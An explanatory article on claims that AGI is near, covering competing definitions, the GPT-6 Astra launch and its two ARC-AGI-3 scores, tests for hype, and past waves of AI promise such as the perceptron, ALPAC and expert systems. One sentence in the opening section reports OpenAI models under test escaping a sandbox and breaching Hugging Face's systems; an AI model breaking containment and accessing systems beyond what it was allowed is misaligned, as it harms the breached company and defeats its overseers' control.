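# Claims that AGI is near: their use in arguments about AI safety, and the effect of hype on public and expert opinion

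## What do people mean when they say AGI is near, and what counts as hype?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists his account alongside eighteen others, which cover AGI and related ideas such as "strong AI" and "superintelligence". The nineteen accounts differ even on whether the idea makes sense. Several companies nonetheless have AGI as their stated goal, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose president announced an "AGI era" in September 2026.

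The systems behind such claims are large language models (LLMs). A company trains an LLM on very large amounts of text until it predicts and produces language well, then trains it further to answer questions, write code and operate other software. When an LLM works through many steps on its own, developers call it an agent. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some stated level of capability, will arrive, and experts' timelines differ by decades.

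Some people who expect AGI within a few years argue that governments and companies must therefore act now on safety. Others call the forecast hype, and some of them dismiss the safety measures as well. People in these debates tend to conflate three separate questions: whether AGI is near, whether those who say so believe it, and whether the risks are real. A forecaster's sincerity does not determine whether the forecast is correct, and AI can do serious damage even if AGI is not near.

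The risks in dispute are present harms, deliberate misuse and loss of control. Present harms include biased decisions, misinformation, fraud and job loss. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite image recognition from Google, Apple and Meta that mistook Black people for gorillas, a fault that remained more than eight years after people first identified it. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) covers the other two risks. OpenAI rates its new model, Astra, as potentially able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step guidance, which could help criminals as well as defenders. And in July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to seal them off, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most extreme loss-of-control risk is existential risk, meaning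 human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### Four ways to define AGI

Much of the apparent disagreement about timelines comes from differing definitions of AGI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature. Two people who expect the same machines in 2030 can still give different dates for AGI.

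The most demanding definitions require an AI to match humans in all kinds of thinking. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar require it to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set a lower bar in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), where an AI has to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. They took ten domains of ability from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, adapted the tests that psychologists give to people, and allowed ten points for each domain. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks in reading and writing and in mathematics, but zero in storing long-term memories. Because a system could gain many points and still lack an ability that every adult has, a score of 57 doesn't mean that GPT-5 was a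 little over halfway to AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition also leaves open whether a system may pass by answering prompts or must also act on its own.

Other definitions are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system has to be broadly capable and do the work without a person directing each step. In a 2023 contract, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed instead that AGI would arrive when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit is a poor measure of capability, because a mediocre product can make a lot of money in a huge market and a brilliant one can be sold at a loss.

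Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, offer a more exact standard. People often take a high score to mean that AGI has arrived, though the makers of the tests seldom do. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, proposes that AGI will be here when nobody can devise a test that is easy for humans and impossible for AI, a condition that solving one test doesn't meet.

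The last kind of claim is a vendor's declaration that AGI has arrived. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra, but gave neither a definition nor further evidence, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes. He had already declared AGI achieved in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. It is hard to think of a result that would count against such a claim. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) raises the wider problem that many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and each tends to follow what that company's best model can do.

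Whether a model seems close to AGI depends on the definition of AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts how Bubeck and colleagues credited GPT-4 with "sparks" of AGI in 2023 because it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. GPT-4 gets barely a quarter of the points on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

### The "AGI era" and the two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried reported that at the press briefing OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman said he had once expected a single big moment, but AGI had come in bits and pieces. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as calling it "not unreasonable to feel" that the era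 had begun. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as an admission that the word has become a marketing term. The launch materials make no formal claim to AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

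Much of the excitement rested on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, tried the environments on about 500 members of the public, and humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

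The difference lies in the harness, the software around a model that sets which tools it can use and what carries over from one request to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and it carries over only the notes that the model writes down. Astra's best result there was 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, which ARC Prize can't read, and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. There Astra reached 99.9%, for $18,817. Even with the reasoning setting at "none" it scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result. (Some reports give 66% for the Standard harness, a figure from a post by Chollet; ARC Prize's own table has 62.7%.)

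Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for the more generous arrangement. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved open problems in mathematics but did badly on these puzzles until OpenAI let it retain its reasoning. That is a fair point, since a person playing the same game doesn't lose her train of thought after each move. ARC Prize's answer is also fair, because only identical conditions allow a comparison between companies. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the test under the Standard conditions. Neither argument supports the comparison that spread most widely, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score still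 rose enormously, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called the model a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The environments are closed, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize had warned when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

So Astra meets the declaration test, since Brockman and Huang declared it. It meets a benchmark test if the benchmark is ARC-AGI-3 and the harness is the adapter. There is little evidence that it meets the charter's definition. Business Standard reports that it scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. The Next Web adds that Astra did better than its predecessor on long knowledge-work projects, but worse by about as much on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic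 value. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, from the commentator's newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that the launch left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations, but grants that the omission disproves nothing. For the definition based on a well-educated adult, the latest published scores are for GPT-5. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

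### When a claim counts as hype

A claim about a technology is hype when it is stronger than the evidence for it at the time. (The consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle" is a different idea, about how expectations of a technology rise and fall.) To apply this test, one has to state the claim precisely, identify the evidence for it, and judge whether the claim goes beyond that evidence and by how much. People may disagree about that judgement, but they can make it without knowing what the speaker believed or intended.

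A company's motive for saying that AGI is near is poor evidence of whether the claim is true. Brian Merchant, in a report for the AI Now Institute, describes AGI as a driver of investment and sales for OpenAI and as a recruitment tool. If he is right, OpenAI has a reason to say that AGI is near whether or not it is, and outsiders have a reason to look harder at the evidence, but they can't infer from this when AGI will arrive. The incentives can also be hard to identify. Until April 2026, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were due to end once OpenAI reached AGI. Tech Trenches finds it suspicious that the "AGI era" came only after a new contract had removed that clause, but OpenAI had more to gain from declaring AGI under the old contract than it does under the new one.

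Whether a false claim is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, which outsiders can rarely establish. The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five of the metrics in its launch post after publishing it, including scores for Anthropic's models and for its own older model, Sol. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers saw the changes as "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under new conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a release, and the record is consistent with either explanation.

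Honest error is distinct from hype, though the two can occur together. The Next Web concedes that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat about harnesses. The comparison exaggerated what the evidence showed, though apparently without intent to mislead. ARC Prize made an error that involved no hype. It had reasonably assumed that AI would keep needing more moves than people to solve an unfamiliar environment, and this turned out to be wrong.

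Bold claims sometimes prove true. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3 earlier in 2026. Anyone who predicted then that a model would pass 60% by September would have sounded like they were selling something, but they would have been right. Whether the prediction was hype would depend on the evidence they had when they made it, since a correct prediction can still be a lucky guess. Similarly, showing that a claim went beyond its evidence does not show that it is false. The same standard applies to sceptics. The claim that AGI is decades away needs as much support as the claim that it is here, and Walsh's claim is also a prediction until somebody runs the test.

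Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the hype around Astra "moves far too quickly" from particular tests to a new era. She seems right by the standard in OpenAI's own charter, because the launch did not show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The slogan "Welcome to the AGI era" got the headlines, but Brockman's longer wording, that it is not unreasonable to feel this way, is so weak that hardly any evidence could contradict it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had shortly before called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said in the same interview that it was "sort of" here. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) recounts that he wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that by August he no longer found the term useful.

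### The argument against AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AI research should stop treating AGI as its guiding goal, and they describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. First, a shared word creates an illusion of consensus. Second, vague concepts lead to bad science, since an experiment without a definite hypothesis can seem to confirm almost anything. Third, researchers present a choice that involves values as purely technical, when calling an ability "intelligent" is partly saying that it is worth having. Fourth, goals are adopted through luck or money rather than merit, as when the AI industry backed hand-written expert systems while the neural networks behind today's LLMs were neglected for decades. Fifth, "generality debt" is the habit of promising a system for everything to put off deciding what it is for. Sixth, the people who set the goal leave out other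 disciplines, affected communities, and anyone who can't afford the computing power.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather AI research aimed at benefiting people than at AGI. They propose naming specific goals, pursuing many of them at once, and letting more people help choose them. One objection is that a better definition of AGI would be enough. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for instance, proposed levels of AGI based on depth and breadth of ability, modeled on the levels for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work may avoid some of the traps. They still reject it, partly because people want AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and partly because the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage utopian and dystopian projections however carefully researchers use them. Warnings that take a technology's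 inflated promises at face value are known as criti-hype.

The point about projections is more persuasive, and the Astra launch supports it. ARC Prize published a definition, both scores and a disclaimer, but people repeated the "99.9%" figure without them. The point about unity is weaker, because medicine pursues health, a notion about as contested as intelligence, through thousands of specific goals. People who cite the argument against safety measures can also miss that it only concerns what researchers should aim at. A company pursuing a badly defined goal can still build something dangerous.

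### Four positions

Opinions about when AGI will come vary independently of opinions about how much harm AI may do, so there are at least four positions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AGI is near and dangerous; he led the writing of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction. Altman represents the view that AGI is near and good. In his launch message, which NDTV's *OpenAI Launches 'World's Most Intelligent' AI Model GPT-6 Astra* reproduces, he hoped for a new generation of entrepreneurship and scientific discovery. He doesn't fit this position perfectly, since in 2023 he also signed a public statement that put extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

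Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks AGI is far off but AI is still risky. He disputes that Astra meets any conventional definition of AGI, according to Expansión, and in 2023 he urged the US Senate to regulate AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks AGI is far off and has argued for years that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence. He dismisses the idea that AI threatens human survival.

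## What happened in earlier waves of AI promise, and do they form a cycle?

People who call today's forecasts hype often say that researchers promised thinking machines in the 1950s and expert machines in the 1980s, and that funding fell both times. Such slumps are usually called AI winters, periods when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after promises fail. Much of this history is accurate, but some of its most quoted lines are not, and several of the promises had little to do with AGI.

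### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron to reporters. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had developed this early neural network, a device that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, without hand-written rules for the task. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* cites a second article from a few days later, headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

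The first article was based on a demonstration in which a program on an ordinary IBM computer learned, after fifty attempts, to tell left from right. Rosenblatt's team also built the Mark I, a room-sized machine with a grid of 400 light sensors, which could sort simple images. It was an advance in machine learning, but it gave no grounds for predicting consciousness.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that simple networks of this kind cannot compute some very easy functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is switched on. Funding for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing", according to a standard textbook. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the line in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funds research on AI risk. Yet today's LLMs are neural networks, much larger and with many layers. Rosenblatt had chosen the right kind of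 machine about half a century before anyone had the computing power and data to make it work well.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

Eight months before the perceptron's debut, Herbert Simon gave the Operations Research Society of America an after-dinner speech that he had written with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of AI. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found beautiful. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Simon added that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

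He had some evidence, since his own group had a program that found proofs in logic, and other programs played fair checkers, designed small electric motors and composed counterpoint. But he also told the audience that successful examples were "still very few" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020).

Simon and Newell's prediction about chess came true after forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, their prediction about a theorem came true after thirty-nine years, in December 1996, when a computer proof made the front page of the New York Times, and music turned out to be easier to computerise than mathematics. Their prediction about psychology has not come true. At least two of their predictions about what machines could do were eventually fulfilled, but these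 took about four times as long as they had predicted.

Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI, because the surrounding passage expects people to keep their advantage in jobs that involve rough terrain, unusual problems or dealing with others face to face. This defence goes a little too far, because Simon was using the economists' idea of comparative advantage, under which people keep the jobs where the machine's lead is smallest, even if the machine is better at all of them. His claim about what machines could technically do had no such limit, and by 1980 it had plainly failed.

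Other forecasts were about as bold. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would start to improve themselves and transform science. By 1970 his date for a machine of superhuman intelligence was about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had named in 1962.

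Many informed people didn't believe Simon. At a panel discussion in 1961, the AI researcher John McCarthy told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce, who had said he was no expert on computers, wasn't persuaded. When Minsky offered to bet on what machines would one day read, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In the oldest known survey of the field, from 1972, about 27% of the 67 British and American computer scientists expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

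### Minsky's "three to eight years"

Many accounts of AI's failed promises repeat a prediction that *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article (Darrach, 1970), attributed to Minsky: a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist "in from three to eight years". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months it would educate itself to genius level. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this a little optimistic and estimated 15 years.

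Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print. Muehlhauser found the denial in two histories of AI and in a later interview in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". One of the histories mentions a long written rebuttal, but no copy has been found. Minsky also recalled that his real view at the time had been McCarthy's joke that success would take from four to four hundred years. The earliest record of him endorsing the joke is from 1981, so he may have misremembered his earlier view in a way that flattered him.

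The article's other errors make it less credible. Darrach misspelled the name of its subject, a Stanford Research Institute robot called Shakey, throughout, and he called Alan Turing "Ronald". He opened with a vivid account of following the robot down a corridor as it searched room after room for a block to push. But Bert Raphael, one of the scientists on the project, said that the team had been changing computers during Darrach's visit and had demonstrated nothing to him. Darrach also wrote that the robot could explore the Moon for months without help, but one historian notes that it could barely manage a straight corridor.

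The quotation is therefore authentic only in the sense that Life printed it, and it is poor evidence of what Minsky thought. It is not needed to show his optimism, because in 1967 he had written under his own name that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That was also a bold prediction, though a generation is much longer than the three to eight years in the Life quotation.

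Darrach's article also quotes Minsky warning that computers might take control for good and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". People worried about AI like to repeat this quotation, but anyone who rejects the forecast because they distrust Darrach's reporting has the same reason to doubt the warning.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating Russian sentences into English. The system had 250 words and six rules of grammar, and its makers had picked sentences it could handle. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, suggested that machines might translate in important fields within five years, perhaps three. The US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for about a decade of research.

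When Georgetown tried to produce useful machine translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, and the whole process was slightly slower and more expensive than human translation. The agencies asked for independent advice, and in 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, ALPAC, chaired by John Pierce, who had remained unconvinced in 1961.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that there was "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". Much of its argument was economic. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the committee asked whether the government needed machine translation at all. It found 500 translators in Washington looking for work and no vacant government post. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a corrected document, while outside contractors took at least 65. Readers also needed about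 twice as long to read uncorrected machine output as a human translation, so a human translator was cheaper for a document with more than 20 readers.

Hutchins thinks the ALPAC committee was right about the poor quality of machine translation but not always fair. It compared the systems of the 1960s unfavourably with the 1954 demonstration, though the later ones had to translate unselected text and two of the four were still prototypes. When 22 translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than translating, eight found it easier and six noticed no difference, but the report emphasised the complaints. Its famous figure of $20 million in wasted spending was also too high, because it included $59,000 for ALPAC itself and a good deal of general computer equipment. Hutchins puts the real sum at $12 to 13 million.

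American public funding for machine translation largely disappeared for some twenty years after the 1966 ALPAC report. Nelson (1967) wrote in Science that the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". The committee had not wanted to end all research on computers and language, and a letter printed with the report recommended spending $2.5 to 3 million a year on computational linguistics. The report also did not cause every closure, since Georgetown's funding had stopped in 1963 and projects at Harvard and two other universities had ended by 1964. A group at the University of Texas kept going until 1975.

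ALPAC was right about the state of machine translation in 1966, but people took its report to mean that machine translation was hopeless. Hutchins found that view still widespread thirty years later. It has since proved wrong, as Dostert's five-year prediction did.

### The Lighthill report

In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He had to judge the broad promise, made in the 1960s, that programs which solved puzzles, moved blocks and played games were early steps towards general intelligence. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, John McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years.

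Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. A central problem was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has 30 options at each step and must plan six steps ahead, there are 729 million possible sequences, so a method that works well on a small puzzle can become useless on a slightly larger one. The programs of the time worked only on problems their makers had carefully simplified.

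The British government used the report to end support for AI research in all but two universities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA also cut its AI funding around this time, partly because Congress now required the work it funded to have a military purpose. Many histories date the first AI winter from these cuts. According to Muehlhauser, most researchers responded by no longer discussing human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term.

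### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

In the next wave, software companies made narrower promises. They offered expert systems, which stored a human specialist's knowledge as a large set of hand-written rules, for tasks like diagnosing diseases or configuring machinery. In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a joint research consortium, and Britain restored much of the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

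Some expert systems worked very well. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to configure orders for new computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 systems in use by 1988 and another 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

The market then shrank as companies discovered that the rules were expensive to maintain and that the systems failed badly on cases their developers hadn't foreseen. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, as ordinary machines became powerful enough to run the same software. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without the intelligent computers it had promised. The science writer John Horgan (2026) recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* that when he went to interview Minsky in 1993, colleagues warned him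 not to ask too bluntly about AI's "falling fortunes".

The expert systems wave comes closest to a financial bubble, but it is weak evidence about AGI forecasts. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three were extrapolations from trends in computing power and had little connection with expert systems. A 1982 article in Fortune opened with talk of "genuine intelligence", but went on to describe how hard researchers found even simple programs, and ended with a section on exaggeration.

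### Driverless cars

In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in 2016 that one of his cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he said he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis to be on the road the following year.

Neither the coast-to-coast drive nor the million robotaxis materialized on schedule. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. By then an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in the same state. Uber gave up its self-driving division in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024. Waymo expanded to other cities.

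Brin's forecast was off by only about three years, if one counts a service in a single metropolitan area, and Musk's was off by much more. Anyone could at least check these forecasts when the dates came. The sociologist Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change set too far ahead to check. No general AI winter followed these missed forecasts. Investors lost patience with many driverless-car companies, while other kinds of AI attracted large investments.

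### The warnings that came with the promises

Warnings about powerful machines are about as old as the promises. In a 1960 article in Science, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued that a machine that learns can exceed its designers' understanding, and may act so fast that they find out too late what it is doing. He concluded that people should be very sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. His examples included game-playing programs and machines that might help to decide on nuclear war. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had discussed, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmer's intentions. Neither argument depended on when AGI would arrive, and Wiener's required only a machine that was fast, able to learn and in charge of something important.

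Good's warning is different because it concerns machines of greater than human intelligence. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. He was wrong about the date, but the reasoning from ultraintelligence to loss of control doesn't depend on it. If that reasoning is sound, the date only affects how soon people need to act.

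Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT worried about machines that already existed. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. He was shocked by how readily people confided in it. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that certain decisions call for human judgement and compassion, so people should not hand them to computers, even if computers became able to make them. This argument does not depend on AGI being possible.

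The phrase "AI winter" began as a warning. At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott opened a panel by describing "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than a few years. He feared that inflated expectations would end in disaster, and he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public. Popular histories often credit this warning to Minsky and Roger Schank, another leading researcher, but the opening remarks that Muehlhauser quotes are McDermott's. Minsky and Schank did complain in Fortune that year that expert systems relied on 20-year-old techniques, which cheaper computers had merely made practical. They feared disappointment, a concern that only made sense if AGI was not near.

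None of these warnings depended on AGI being close, and one kind depended on it being some way off. Some of the people who gave warnings had also made promises. Minsky made bold forecasts in the 1960s and cast doubt on other people's in the 1980s, and I. J. Good made a forecast and gave a warning in the same article.

### Gartner's curve

Many people fit this history to a diagram that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995, the hype cycle. Time runs along the bottom and expectations run up the side. It has five stages:

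- The **innovation trigger** is a breakthrough or demonstration that attracts attention, often before there is a usable product.
- At the **peak of inflated expectations**, a few successes get wide publicity and companies rush in.
- In the **trough of disillusionment**, the products fall short, interest drops and some suppliers fail.
- On the **slope of enlightenment**, the remaining users learn what the technology is good for, and better versions appear.
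- At the **plateau of productivity**, mainstream customers adopt it and expectations settle at a realistic level.

The curve appeals to investors and ministers because it seems to show what comes next. On this view, a crash is coming if AI is at the peak, and it is a good time to invest if AI is in the trough. Such predictions work only if technologies pass through the stages in order and observers can tell which stage a technology has reached before they know the outcome.

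There isn't much support for either condition. In 2010, Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer tested the model by following technologies through Gartner's own annual charts, and found that many did not move along the curve as the model predicts. In 2016, Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert reviewed the existing research and found inconsistent patterns, with different researchers measuring expectations in different ways. The sociologist Arie Rip had earlier called the curve a "folk theory". Bareis repeats this criticism, and the complaint that the curve has no empirical basis, in *Ask Me Anything!*, a preprint on how ChatGPT became an object of hype.

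The vertical axis has no unit. "Expectations" could mean the number of news stories, their tone, the money invested or specialists' forecasts, and these need not move together. Around 1984, investment in expert systems was rising quickly while many senior researchers were already gloomy, so AI could be placed before or after the peak, depending on the measure.

Survivorship bias makes the curve look more accurate than it is. People remember technologies that crashed and recovered, such as internet commerce after 2000, and forget those that never recovered or never had a peak. The curve also predicts a recovery without specifying when. Its defenders can therefore always say that a technology that hasn't recovered is still in the trough, so almost no evidence could count against the model.

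The waves of AI fit the hype cycle loosely at best. Neural networks did go from excitement to neglect to wide use, but this took about fifty years and included a smaller revival in the 1980s. Machine translation also recovered, but only after researchers had replaced hand-written grammar rules with statistical methods and then with neural networks, so the technology that reached the plateau was hardly the one that had fallen into the trough. Expert systems have never regained their standing of the mid-1980s, although rule-based software remains in ordinary use under other names. Some driverless-car companies were closing while another was expanding into new cities. An investor who relied on the curve in 1970, 1988 or 2022 could have concluded only that the technology might eventually recover.

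### How promises attract the means to fulfil them

Sociologists of technology offer a different account, called the sociology of expectations, in which promises affect how a technology turns out. Gartner's curve instead treats expectations as phases that a technology passes through. A bold promise attracts money, researchers and political support, and enough of these may enable the people who made the promise to keep it. Others who have committed themselves to the promise also have their own reasons to want it kept.

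Japan's Fifth Generation project did not produce intelligent computers, but its announcement was enough to make competitors set up a consortium in the United States and restore research funding in Britain. They acted before anybody could know whether the promise was true. Pessimism can influence research in the same way. After the ALPAC report, researchers found it almost shameful to admit an interest in machine translation, and a field with few researchers and little money was unlikely to prove the sceptics wrong.

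Harro van Lente, Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine used this approach in 2013 to compare the hype around internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. The peaks and disappointments had quite different shapes in the three cases. They looked for the reasons in how expectations for a particular project were tied to expectations for the whole field and to broader hopes in society. If one gene-therapy trial fails, for example, the effect on expectations for the field depends largely on whether people blame the trial or the idea of gene therapy. This approach explains more than a single standard curve does, but it is much less useful for prediction.

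The published version of Bareis's study (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, puts more emphasis on the people who profit from hype. Bareis argues that promoters exploit uncertainty about the future, and that journalists, investors and users spread their claims because they gain something too. He thinks the promoters are indifferent to whether what they say is true. This is hard to reconcile with the early history, in which Simon, Good and Minsky acted as if they cared about being right. They risked their reputations by predicting dates, and Good revised his when they began to look wrong.

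Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of AI, argues that the story of summers and winters is a simplification. The historians Muehlhauser compares disagree about when the first winter was, which supports this objection. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook dates "a dose of reality" from 1966, while others begin with the cuts of 1973. Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey, describes 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", when the promise of applications kept overall funding up despite the trouble Lighthill had caused for basic research. Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" in 1974, the year after the Lighthill report, and noticed the mood change only when he returned as a graduate student.

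Britain had an AI winter while parts of American AI were growing, and machine translation had one while other branches of AI were in fashion, so it is more accurate to say that particular programmes lost particular funders. Researchers did lose their jobs, and in 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT worried that romantic expectations would lead to "great disappointment, as happened before". But this history gives no basis for predicting when the next winter will come.

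### How the present wave compares

Today's promises resemble those of the 1950s and 1960s more than those of the 1980s. They are again about general intelligence, and their deadlines are even shorter. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Hendrix (2026) plays a clip from early 2026 in which Musk says AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and no later than the next. Simon had allowed ten years for his chess prediction to come true. The forecasters' motives are less similar, since Simon was a professor with no product to sell, while most of the best-known forecasts now come from heads of companies that sell AI or are raising money to build it.

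Financially, the present wave is closer to the expert-systems boom. Companies pay for LLMs because they find them useful, as Digital Equipment did with R1. The scale is much larger now. The whole AI industry was worth billions of dollars in 1988, and the biggest LLM developers each take in billions a year. But the expert-systems market failed even though it had paying customers. R1 remained useful while the companies that had hoped to sell hundreds of systems like it were failing. A technology can earn revenue from customers who find it useful and still be worth less than investors have paid for it.

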